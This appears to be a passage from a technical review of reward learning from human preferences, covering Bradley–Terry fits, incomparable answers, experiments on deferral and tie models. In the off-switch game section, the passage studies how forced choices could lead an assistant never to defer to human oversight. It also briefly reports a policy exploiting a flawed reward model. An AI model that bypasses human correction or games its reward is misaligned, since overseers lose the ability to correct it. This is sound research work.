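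Here β ≥ 0 measures how strongly the true difference affects the choice, and η covers other influences, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format. With β = 1 and η = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

A utility difference of 0.2 with β = 1 and a difference of 4 with β = 0.05 both give log odds of 0.2, so about 55% of annotators choose the better answer in either case. Xing describes the first pair as hard to judge because the answers are close in quality, and the second as hard because the difference is hidden. A Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs the same small margin. This is most worrying for safety, because a harmful answer may look fine to a hurried reader.

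More labels of the same kind do not solve the problem, because they only determine the sum η + β × Δ. Even if an analyst knows β and knows that η is zero, weak attention increases the number of labels needed. If the true difference between two answers is 1 and the analyst wants at most a 5% chance of picking the worse one, Xing's bound requires at least 4 labels when β is 1 and at least 325 when β is 0.1.

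Attention that varies between pairs can also make the labels inconsistent with any single score. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of X over Z must equal the log odds of X over Y plus those of Y over Z. In an example from Xing, X is truly best and Z worst, but the difference between Y and Z is much easier to see than the other two. At one setting, the log odds are 0.4 for X over Y, 2 for Y over Z and 0.4 for X over Z, where the model requires 2.4. A majority picks the better option in every pair, but with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z, so the model ranks Y above X.

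Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 57,477 contests between 64 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two language models. Excluding ties, which made up 31% of the contests, and model pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The part of the log odds that no set of scores could fit, called the cyclic component, made up 4.2% of their total squared size (p = 0.008). Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and exceed 3.5% one time in twenty.

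The effect is real but small. A single score per model loses an estimated 0.0013 bits of information per comparison once sampling noise is removed. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06. The excess was largest for coding prompts, as expected if attention were the cause, but the votes were too few to confirm this.

Xing also cautions that pooling different voters and prompts can create a cyclic component even when every voter is attentive. Incomparability can create one too. Suppose the sleeping-pill judge chooses A⁺ over A nine times in ten and flips a coin whenever B is involved. Her log odds are 0 for A⁺ over B and 0 for B over A. If each option had a single score, her log odds for A⁺ over A would be the sum of these, 0, but they are about 2.2. The Arena votes are therefore evidence against one exact score per model, but they don't show which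 of these causes is responsible.

Response times may help to identify differences that choices don't reveal. Xing reanalysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The choices showed which bar people thought was closer but almost nothing about the size of the difference. Response times carried some information about the size, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. But the task had a correct answer and only one objective, so the results do not show how long people take to choose between incomparable options.

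### What choices can and cannot reveal

Wang argues that choice behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. Someone who books a holiday in Lisbon rather than Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily between incommensurable cities, or may have found the choice hard and then formed a preference by thinking about it, and the booking doesn't show which. The argument is convincing for a dataset of forced choices, but several experiments have given people more ways to respond, such as putting off the choice, leaving it to chance or picking both options.

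Psychologists, including Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir in 1992, have studied why people put off choices. In an anecdote from that literature, the economist Thomas Schelling went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither, although he would have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. Indifference does not explain this well, because a shopper who considers both equally good loses nothing by taking either.

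Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, turned this into an experiment with real goods. They showed 282 participants all 26 possible sets of two to five headsets, chosen to have similar prices but different strengths. 128 participants had to choose from every set, while the other 154 could answer "I'm not choosing now". One participant in four won a headset from a randomly drawn set. Winners who had deferred on that set paid £1 in the first experiment or 50 pence in the second, and then had to choose a headset from it.

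About a third of the participants who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred on nearly half of the sets. One participant chose headset v from one set and headset z from another, but deferred when v and z were the only options. A model in which people choose only when one option is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise defer, fitted 81% of the deferrers better than a complete ranking did, and fitted 30% of them perfectly.

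Forcing people to choose also seemed to make them less consistent. In the group that could defer, 71% made choices that fitted a single ranking, against 57% in the group that had to choose. Much of this gap arises because people who defer make fewer choices, and it is easier to be consistent over fewer choices. After the researchers subtracted the share of people who would have been consistent if they had chosen at random, the figures were 61% and 57%. The difference was clearer among people who scored high on an indecisiveness questionnaire, of whom 78% were consistent when they could defer and 47% when they could not. Among the most decisive people, the figures were 72% and 70%.

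Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences. In the first experiment, they excluded 58 people who had deferred when only one headset was on offer, because a difficult comparison could not explain that choice. The fee for deferring was also a weak deterrent. Participants had only a one-in-four chance of winning, and the draw picked one set out of 26, so deferring once in the second experiment cost about half a penny on average, which an indifferent person might pay to avoid thinking.

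In the first experiment, participants could try on the headsets before the final choice, so they may have deferred to learn more about them. In the second, participants could not try them on, yet they deferred about as often. Wanting to try the headsets therefore explains little of the deferring, though some people may still have wanted more time to think.

In an experiment with gambles, Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, had people choose repeatedly between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or leave the choice to a random device. As the lottery's odds improve, someone with a complete ranking should normally be indifferent at one point at most. About half of the participants left the choice to chance more than once. Some people like to randomise, so a second experiment tested whether participants would pay a small amount to do so.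 Of those who randomised repeatedly, about half never paid, as the researchers would expect if their preferences were incomplete, and about a third always did. Cettolin and Riedl also report that mistakes and the kind of detection threshold found in semiorders do not explain the pattern.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let participants say when they could not rank two gambles, and paid them according to preferences estimated from their answers. About 40% reported some incompleteness, but infrequently. Incompleteness was about as common among people with precise beliefs about the odds as among people with vague ones, and it also occurred when the odds were known. This is the most direct evidence here that missing information is not the only cause, because people who know the odds can still be unsure how much risk they want.

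A third approach comes close to the small-improvement test. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, who offered people a slightly better gamble, a slightly larger sum of money, or the right to choose between the original gamble and sum a week later. An indifferent person should take one of the improved options, so Danan and Ziegelmeyer interpreted a preference for waiting as a sign of incomplete preferences. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, go further and work out which choices fit broad classes of complete preferences, so that any other choice reveals an inability to rank the options. They found such choices, and concluded that people randomise because they are indifferent, because they want to hedge, and because their preferences are incomplete.

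Not every experiment finds a role for incompleteness. Bouacida used a method that recovers all the options a person would be willing to choose from a set, and found that indifference was widespread. Allowing for incomplete preferences or detection thresholds explained no more of the behaviour than a complete ranking did. A model with complete preferences that also let choices vary with the set of options on offer explained 96% of the observed choices.

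Wang's claim is therefore too strong as a general statement about behaviour. A small fee or improvement, if large enough to notice, gives an indifferent person a reason to act differently from someone who cannot rank the options. Separating incomparability from uncertainty is harder. The best evidence for it comes from gambles whose odds the experimenter controls, and nobody controls the information in a pair of chatbot answers that precisely.

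Wang also doubts that developers could just add an "incommensurable" button. Annotators would need conceptual training to tell incommensurability apart from indifference and uncertainty, and a small group of trained experts would not represent the public. The experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) relies less on such concepts. Participants could select several options from a set, and some participants could also decline to choose. Selecting several options suggests indifference between them, while declining to choose suggests indecision. An annotation form could offer the same responses, but annotators paid by the pair might decline to avoid reading a long answer, so declining would have to take at least as much effort as choosing.

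## What a score learns when annotators must choose

When an annotation form offers no way to decline, a judge who cannot rank two answers must still pick one, and what the reward model learns depends on how she picks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) suggests that she may weigh the objectives against each other, using weights that exist only in her head and that she cannot keep constant from one comparison to the next. The paper therefore models her weights as a new random draw for each comparison.

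### Three percentages that no score fits

In the sleeping-pill example, let w now be the weight the judge puts on helpfulness, so that safety gets the remaining 1 − w. The answers are then worth

A: 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w

A⁺: 3.5w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2.5w

B: w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2w

Suppose every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A beats B when w is above ½, which happens 50% of the time. A⁺ beats B when w is above 4/9, which happens 55.6% of the time. A⁺ beats A whenever helpfulness has any weight, which happens 100% of the time.

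In the Bradley–Terry model, the even split between A and B means that they have equal scores. Odds of 1.25 to 1 for A⁺ over B put A⁺ above both by log 1.25, or about 0.22. With that lead, A⁺ should beat A only 55.6% of the time, but the judge always chooses A⁺ over A, which would require an infinite lead. No set of scores matches all three percentages, so training can only fit them approximately. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.94 for A⁺, 0 for B and −0.68 for A.

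| Pair | Judge's choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A⁺ over A | 100% | 83.6% |
| A⁺ over B | 55.6% | 72.0% |
| B over A | 50% | 66.4% |

The scores now rank B above A, a preference the judge never expressed. She chose A and B equally often, but the model predicts that B beats A two times in three. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A lost every comparison with A⁺, which lowers A's score, while B won almost half of its comparisons with A⁺. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other answers are in the dataset. If the dataset contained a version of B with a safety of 3.5 instead of A⁺, the same calculation would put A above B by 0.68.

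Few datasets would reveal the misfit. If the judge sees each pair only once, her labels form a cycle (A⁺ over A, A over B, B over A⁺) with probability ½ × 4/9, or about 22%. In the other 78% of cases, the three labels form an ordinary ranking and do not show that she could not rank B.

### From a narrow lead to a near-certain answer

Further training magnifies any lead in the score, because the ideal trained model raises the preference odds to the power 1/β. If the reference model produces A⁺ and B equally often and the score fits this pair exactly, then at β = 0.1 the odds of 1.25 become 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3. A 56–44 split among forced choices therefore becomes roughly 90–10 among the answers that users see. At β = 0.7, it becomes only 58–42.

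The compromise scores make this worse. A⁺ leads B by 0.94, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 12,500. B's lead of 0.68 over A multiplies the odds by more than 900, although the judge chose each equally often. As the first section noted, actual training falls well short of this optimum, so these figures show which way training pushes a chatbot, not how a particular one behaves.

Magnifying a lead is desirable when one answer really is better. If 56% of hurried annotators spot that an answer is correct, users should get the correct answer every time. Showing users A⁺ is also permissible if they cannot rank it against B. But the warning about withdrawal then almost disappears from the chatbot's answers, only because 4/9 is slightly less than ½.

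### How a rational judge comes to look irrational

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon focus mainly on what a learner infers about the judge. When she has to choose between the same two incomparable options on different days, she sometimes reverses her choice. A learner that assumes a single utility can model these reversals only as mistakes.

They prove this for weights that cluster closely around a usual value t. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which option x leads option y on the two objectives, and let d = t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂ be its lead at the usual weight. Then

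chance of choosing x ≈ Φ(d / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|))

where τ measures how much the weight varies and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. This is the formula for someone who has one utility and makes random errors, except that the size of the errors differs between pairs. The errors are largest when the objectives conflict, because d₁ and d₂ then have opposite signs.

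For example, let t be ½ and τ be 0.05. At equal weights, A⁺ leads both A and B by 0.25. Under the formula, a judge is practically certain to choose A⁺ over A, since A⁺ is better on helpfulness and equal on safety. But she chooses A⁺ over B only 87% of the time, despite the same lead. She therefore appears unreliable when the objectives conflict, even though she never contradicts herself when one answer dominates the other.

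The appearance of unreliability matters in a game that Benavoli and colleagues adapt from earlier work on AI systems that people can switch off. An assistant has a proposal that might improve on the current plan. It can carry out the proposal, do nothing, or defer to a person, who either approves the proposal or switches the assistant off. The assistant's goal is to do what is best for the person, which it learns from her comparisons.

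If the assistant is certain of her utility and believes that she makes mistakes, deferring is never its best move, because it already knows which option has the higher utility and asking her can only introduce an error. Deferring can be worthwhile if the assistant is uncertain about her utility, since it may learn something from her answer. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, an assistant that used only its best estimate of the utility never deferred, while assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

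Forced choices can lead the assistant to believe that the judge makes mistakes. When she picks B over A⁺, an assistant that has learned a higher score for A⁺ counts this as an error, although both picks were permissible. Benavoli and colleagues prove that allowing her to report incomparability removes the problem. If she is rational, no other move is then better on every objective than deferring, whether or not the assistant is uncertain. This does not guarantee that the assistant will defer, since it may pick another move even when none is better on every objective. The result also fails if the judge does make mistakes and the assistant is certain of her utilities.

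The argument applies most directly to learners that output one number with no measure of uncertainty, such as ordinary reward models. But a chatbot in standard training does not play this game, and it usually has no separate option to defer to the annotator. The theorem shows that a forced label can create a bad incentive, but it is not evidence that current chatbots avoid supervision for this reason.

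### Simulated judges who may keep both options

In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) used simulated judges to test whether a learner predicts better when the judge can refuse to choose. In one experiment, every object had one of two hidden types, and each of the three possible pairings of types had its own utility. A forced judge compared two objects using only the utility for their pairing, much as someone might compare two laptops by weight but a laptop and a desktop by speed. Such choices can produce cycles. A second judge saw the same pairs but picked an object only if it was better on all three utilities, and otherwise kept both.

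The team trained three existing methods on the forced choices and its own method, which learns several utilities, on the choices where the judge could pick both objects. Its method predicted held-out choices more accurately than the others. When the simulation had only one utility, the team's method was identical to the best existing method, so the advantage came from the conflict between utilities. The team concludes that a judge with conflicting utilities should be able to report incomparability. However, the two judges produce different kinds of label, and one kind may be easier to predict.

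Another experiment used five engineering and science datasets that record three measurements per item, such as the roughness, strength and elongation of a 3D-printed part. The simulated judge preferred an item if it was better on all three measurements. When the measurements conflicted, the researchers either kept both items or forced a choice, by flipping a coin or picking the item better on two of the three. The table compares their method with one that learns a single utility.

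| Dataset | Both items kept, several utilities | Two out of three, one utility | Coin flip, one utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printing | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| EDM | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Jura | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Slump | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

On average, replacing the coin flip with the two-out-of-three rule raises accuracy by about six percentage points, and keeping both items adds about three more. So how much a forced choice lowers accuracy depends heavily on how the judge resolves the conflict. Coin flips also limit accuracy if they appear in the test data, since nobody can predict them more than half the time. Benavoli and colleagues add that if the judge combines the utilities with fixed weights, her choices are consistent and a single-utility model is among the best options. Neither experiment involved people, so the experiments test the effects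 of a certain kind of forced choice, not how often annotators choose that way.

### When people conflict instead of objectives

The random weight could also describe a group of annotators. If each annotator has a fixed weight and the developer asks a new annotator about each pair, the percentages are the same as for one judge whose weight keeps changing. Results from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, therefore apply to both cases.

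Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) studied reward learning when the labels depend on a *hidden context*, such as who the annotator is or which objective they have in mind. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) summarise the main finding in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*: the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. In the example, A⁺ wins 100% and 55.6% in its two contests, B wins 50% and 44.4%, and A wins 50% and 0%. The averages are 78%, 47% and 25%, and the fitted scores follow the same order.

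The Borda count can rank two answers in the opposite order from a majority vote. Suppose A has a helpfulness of 3.1 instead of 3. It then beats B 51.2% of the time, so a majority ranks the answers A⁺, A, B. But A still loses every comparison with A⁺, so its average win rate is about 26%, compared with 47% for B, and the fitted score puts B above A.

Hidden context can also make the winning answer differ from the one with the highest average utility, because votes don't measure how strongly annotators prefer an answer. Suppose 60 annotators give helpfulness a weight of 0.4 and 40 give it a weight of 0.9. The 60 value A at 1.8 and B at 2.2, so they slightly prefer B. The 40 value A at 2.8 and B at 1.2, so they strongly prefer A. If the two groups' units are comparable, average utility is 2.2 for A and 1.8 for B, but B wins the vote 60–40. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the ideal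 trained model gives B about 98% of the time.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) proposes protecting minorities by learning separate rewards for different groups and maximising the reward of whichever group does worst. In the example, this rule would give each answer half the time, for an average of 2.0 in both groups. But it requires groups with stable preferences, so it does not apply to a single judge whose weight changes with every comparison.

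A more basic requirement is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher. The Borda count guarantees this when each answer has its own score, all pairs are compared equally often, and every annotator has a consistent ranking. Whoever prefers X to Y also prefers X to everything they rank below Y, so X wins at least as often. The guarantee can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, because changing one weight changes the scores of many answers. Ge and colleagues analysed this case in 2024, and Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since found a reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss that enforces agreement with both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities.

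Dong and colleagues ask whether richer features would help. They start from the fact that any scalar score requires log odds to be additive, so they must sum to zero around a cycle. Majorities can violate this requirement. If two-thirds of people prefer y₁ to y₂, two-thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two-thirds prefer y₃ to y₁, the log odds sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.1.

They then split the loss beyond what chance makes unavoidable into two parts. One part comes from answers that have identical features, and the other from preferences that no score can fit even though the answers' features differ. Suppose the features omit the clearer layout of A⁺. A and A⁺ then count as the same answer, which beats B 52.8% of the time on average. A score can fit that figure exactly, but it cannot rank A⁺ above A. Features that include layout remove this failure, but the score must then fit the three separate percentages,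 which no score can do.

Under mild conditions, richer features can only reduce a lower bound on the first part and raise a lower bound on the second. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and votes on chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Making a reward model bigger therefore does not resolve conflicting preferences, though the experiments used fixed sentence encoders rather than the large language models that developers now use to build reward models.

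### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement among real annotators using individual labels from two datasets that had previously released only aggregated ones: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. They called a pair contested if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, excluding pairs where every annotator chose a tie or a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

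The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed. The most common cause was length, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Other causes were formatting, unclear requests and whether the chatbot should refuse. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 24% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Most disagreement therefore reflected what people wanted rather than carelessness, although the samples are not enough to tell whether each annotator had a firm preference or was torn.

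They then trained reward models and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One type learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when most saw a tie. The average difference was 1.22 for contested pairs and 1.34 for pairs where each answer had annotators who strongly preferred it, so the model scored pairs more like clear wins when the disagreement was stronger.

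Bradley–Terry models did no better. If their margins reflected disagreement, strongly contested pairs would have smaller margins than other pairs. On a measure of how often this held, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, models trained on the aggregated label scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Models trained on every individual label scored 0.438 and 0.489. The margin of a standard reward model was therefore not a useful sign of whether people disagreed.

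A language model acting as the judge had the same weakness. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators considered ties, so it could decline to pick one when the answers were similar. But it named a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8%) as when they agreed on which answer was better (73.1%).

Later studies of the same data support parts of this account. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts, two pools that each supplied two labels per pair. Both pools were internally unanimous on only 27.6% of the 10,461 pairs. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that disagreement often forms clusters or opposite poles instead of a small spread around an average, a pattern that is hard to explain as random error.

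Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley–Terry models on four datasets with split votes. Models that learned from the share of votes had smaller margins than models that learned only the majority's choice. Margins can be smaller overall without being smaller where people disagree, so this result does not necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues. In the earlier experiment on MultiPref, training on every label reduced the higher-scoring answer's predicted chance of winning from 79% to 67% even for pairs on which annotators agreed.

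Keeping the vote shares had mixed effects on accuracy. When Fang and colleagues trained on MultiPref, their majority-label model was more accurate than the model that kept the vote shares on one benchmark (75.9% to 71.7%) and less accurate on another (57.1% to 59.3%). The difference was clearer when they trained a language model to maximise the scores. The quality of its answers soon fell when it was trained on the majority-label scores, because it learned to exploit their flaws. They measured quality in this experiment with another scalar reward model.

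Several scores per answer can match the votes better than one can. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small group of reward models so that the share of models that score an answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The group matched the votes more closely than any single model that always picks the same winner could, and most of the gain came from the first six or so models. The forced judge shows why this works. Each weight w defines an ordinary scalar utility, and drawing one of these utilities at random reproduces all three of her percentages.

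### What forced choices still reveal

One argument for forcing annotators to choose is that someone must decide how much safety to give up for more helpfulness, and forced choices provide much more evidence about acceptable trade-offs than refusals to choose do.

A developer could work out how often the random-weight judge uses each weight by having her compare B with enough versions of A that have the same safety but different helpfulness h. She picks the version of A when w is above 2/(h + 1), which happens half the time at h = 3, 60% of the time at h = 4, and 75% of the time at h = 7. A judge who declined every one of these comparisons would reveal only that her range of weights is wide.

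A developer might then sensibly use the average. At w = ½, A and B are both worth 2 and A⁺ is worth 2.25. The resulting ranking is complete, preserves the one preference the judge really has, and settles the other comparisons in a way that reflects how she tends to choose. The formula from Benavoli and colleagues also supports using the average, since a judge whose weights cluster around t chooses the option that is better at t more than half the time.

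But an ordinary reward model does not compute this average. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a given difference in score produces the same odds in every pair, so it treats her certainty about A⁺ and A as evidence of a huge difference in quality. A developer who wants the average weight needs both a model in which choices are less predictable when objectives conflict and separate information about the objectives.

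With two objectives, a judge forced to choose will also usually pick the option that is better at her median weight, when the right average is her mean weight. If she uses a weight of 0.4 on 60% of occasions and 0.9 on the other 40%, the same split as between the two groups of annotators above, her median is 0.4 and she usually picks B. Her mean is 0.6, at which A is better.

The defence depends most of all on the assumption that the annotator weighs the objectives. Annotators who pick the first answer, the longer answer or a random one when they are stuck reveal nothing about trade-offs, but their choices are recorded in the same form as everyone else's. An experimenter could check for this by varying h. If annotators weigh the objectives, the share choosing A should rise smoothly as A becomes more helpful, whereas if they flip a coin when stuck, it should stay at half until A is clearly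 better.

### Scoring pairs instead of answers

If one score per answer cannot fit the three percentages, a developer can drop the scores and model each pair directly. A *general preference model* takes both answers as input and outputs the chance that people prefer the first. It can learn all three percentages (50%, 55.6% and 100%) and can represent cycles. However, it has to learn regularities such as transitivity from examples. For this reason, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, consider the approach best suited to large datasets.

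In 2024, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on how often people prefer one answer to another, without giving each answer its own score. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) describes the method as a game between two language models. Each model produces an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The goal of training is to find the model that does best against its toughest opponent, with a penalty on both for straying from the reference model.

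This repairs the misfit but changes little for the conflicting pair. A⁺ beats A every time and B 55.6% of the time, so without the penalty the winning strategy is always to give A⁺. With the penalty, Koriyama and Liang show that the game has the same solution as RLHF whenever the payoff for a pair equals a difference of scores, which is always possible with only two answers. If the payoff is the log odds and β is 0.1, a neutral reference model again ends up at 90–10 for A⁺ over B. If the payoff is the winning probability minus one half, the split is a milder 64–36, though a smaller β would restore the imbalance.

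A general preference model also captures how often annotators prefer one answer to another, but not why. When A and B split the votes evenly, the payoff between them is zero. If they are the only two answers, training leaves the reference model's odds between them unchanged. The result is the same whether the annotators were indifferent, torn, divided into firm camps or unaware of a flaw in one answer.

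Repeat labels can distinguish firm camps from the other cases, and they also show how deep the division is. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) compares two rates: how often two annotators disagree about a pair, and how often one annotator disagrees with their own earlier label. With votes coded as +1 and −1, the first rate minus the second equals half the variance between annotators' average votes, which measures persistent disagreement. For an evenly split pair, the difference is 50 percentage points if the annotators belong to firm camps and zero if they all choose at random.

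Few public datasets allow even this check. *Whose Gold?* notes that multi-annotator datasets rarely keep each person's labels, and that PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same pair.

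## Recording incomparable pairs as ties

Some annotation forms let a judge call two answers equally good, and a developer can also record every refusal to choose as a tie. Either way, the sleeping-pill judge's three labels become A⁺ is better than A, A ties with B, and A⁺ ties with B. Chance can decide the two comparisons with B when she is forced to choose, and recording ties prevents that. But a tie means that the two answers have equal scores, which she never claimed.

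### Half a win for each answer

The simplest way to record a tie is the half-and-half label from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 protocol. For a pair with margin m, the loss is

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

The loss rises from 0.693 when the two scores are equal to 1.127 when they differ by 2. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that its slope is ½ tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the scores. Training therefore pulls the scores together. The pull is weak when they are close and levels off when they are far apart.

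A developer can get the same effect by adding the pair to the dataset twice with opposite winners, or by picking the winner at random. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* recommends either method for answers of equal value. A half-and-half label therefore has the same effect, on average, as a forced choice in which the judge flips a fair coin.

For the sleeping-pill judge, the labels contradict each other. If A and B have equal scores, and A⁺ and B do too, then A and A⁺ have equal scores, yet the remaining label puts A⁺ above A. With one comparison of each kind, the best compromise places A⁺ and A at the same distance s on either side of B. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

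tanh(s/2) = 2σ(−2s)

and s is about 0.76. The scores are therefore 0.76 for A⁺, 0 for B and −0.76 for A. The model predicts that A⁺ beats A 82% of the time, that A⁺ beats B 68% of the time and that B beats A 68% of the time. The judge stated neither of the last two preferences. At β = 0.1, with a neutral reference model, the ideal trained model would give A⁺ about 1,900 times as often as B, and B about 1,900 times as often as A.

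Changing the mix of labels reduces one error only by increasing another. With ten ties of each kind for every comparison of A⁺ with A, s falls to 0.17. The invented preferences almost disappear from the model's predictions, but so does the one preference the judge has, since the model now predicts that A⁺ beats A only 58% of the time.

### A tie as an exchange rate

*Tie training* points out that equality is a stronger constraint than inequality. A preference only restricts a model's weights to one side of a boundary, while a tie restricts them to the boundary itself.

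Suppose the score is a times helpfulness plus b times safety. The judge's preference for A⁺ over A implies only that a is positive. A tie between A and B, which differ by 2 points on each objective in opposite directions, implies that b = a. A tie between A⁺ and B implies that 2.5a = 2b, or b = 1.25a. The fit falls halfway between these, at b = 1.125a, which makes a point of safety worth 1.125 points of helpfulness. But the judge's refusals to rank either pair show only that the exchange rates she considers reasonable, in points of helpfulness per point of safety, include some below 1 and some above 1.25.

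With more data, the learned rate may be sensible for a developer who needs some exchange rate. The judge who accepts any weight on safety from 0.5 to 2 leaves B unranked against versions of A with a helpfulness between 2 and 5. If a developer records ties spread evenly over that range, the best-fitting weight is 1.25, the midpoint of the weights she accepts. But no single rate makes all those pairs equal, so training also reduces a and b to bring the scores closer together, and both objectives count for less than her clear preferences justify.

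That reduction is useful when the features in question should not count at all. Moya and colleagues define a tie as two answers with identical *core* features, which the preference depends on, and different *spurious* features, which only happen to predict the labels. An answer's length can be spurious. The pull towards equal scores acts only on features that differ within the pair, so a tie between answers of different lengths weakens the model's reliance on length but not on the features the answers share.

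An experiment in *Tie training* shows how large the benefit can be. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between hotels. A hotel's value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities, but in the training data irrelevant details such as the street number were almost perfectly correlated with that value. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly in 92% of cases like those in training and in 64% when the researchers reversed the correlation. Adding 30% ties between hotels that differed sharply in the irrelevant details raised accuracy on the reversed cases to 87% and left accuracy on cases like those in training at 92%.

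A conflicting pair does not meet Moya and colleagues' definition of a tie, because its core features differ. If a developer labels it a tie anyway, the model learns to discount helpfulness and safety. *Tie training* reports that near-ties work almost as well as exact ones, but an incomparable pair need not be a near-tie. For example, at a safety weight of 0.5, a version of A with a helpfulness of 4.9 is worth 2.9 points more than B, and the judge still declines to rank them.

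### A separate outcome for ties

Half-and-half labels leave the Bradley–Terry model as it was, with only two possible outcomes. Statisticians worked out how to add a third long before anyone trained language models on preferences. Write λ for e raised to an answer's score, so that the Bradley–Terry chance that y₁ wins is λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed

P(y₁ wins) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + θλ₂)

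P(tie) = (θ² − 1)λ₁λ₂ / ((λ₁ + θλ₂)(λ₂ + θλ₁))

where θ is at least 1, and a larger θ makes ties more common. As Chen, Yang and colleagues recount, Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges cannot express a real preference because their "sense of perception is not sharp enough". The judge perceives the margin plus some random noise. She names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α = log θ, and otherwise declares a tie. The chance that y₁ wins is then σ(m − α), the Bradley–Terry curve shifted by α. This is a noisy version of Luce's semiorders.

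In 1970 Roger Davidson started from a different principle, Luce's choice axiom. It requires the ratio between the two answers' chances of winning to equal λ₁/λ₂, however often judges declare ties. The Rao–Kupper model violates this. At a margin of 1 with θ = 3, it predicts that y₁ wins 4.4 times as often as y₂, where the axiom requires 2.7 times. Davidson kept the axiom and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which gives

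P(y₁ wins) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν√(λ₁λ₂))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ₁λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν√(λ₁λ₂))

where ν is at least 0 and does the same job as θ. Setting θ = 1 or ν = 0 turns either model back into Bradley–Terry.

Dividing through by the strengths shows how the chance of a tie depends on the margin:

Rao–Kupper: P(tie) = (θ² − 1) / (1 + θ² + θ(e^m + e^(−m)))

Davidson: P(tie) = 2ν / (2ν + e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2))

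In both models a tie is most likely when the scores are equal, because the sum of an exponential and its reciprocal is smallest at m = 0. The probability of a tie is then (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) for Rao–Kupper and ν/(1 + ν) for Davidson, which are both one half if θ = 3 and ν = 1. A tie label is therefore evidence under either model that the scores are close.

The sleeping-pill judge's three labels show how this affects incomparable answers. The table gives the best fit to one label of each kind, with θ = 3 and ν = 1. In every fit, B scores 0, and A is as far below 0 as A⁺ is above it.

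| Model | Score of A⁺ | A⁺ against A: win, tie, loss | A⁺ against B: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half labels | 0.76 | 82%, none, 18% | 68%, none, 32% |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.90 | 67%, 28%, 5% | 45%, 43%, 12% |
| Davidson | 1.51 | 67%, 30%, 3% | 46%, 43%, 10% |

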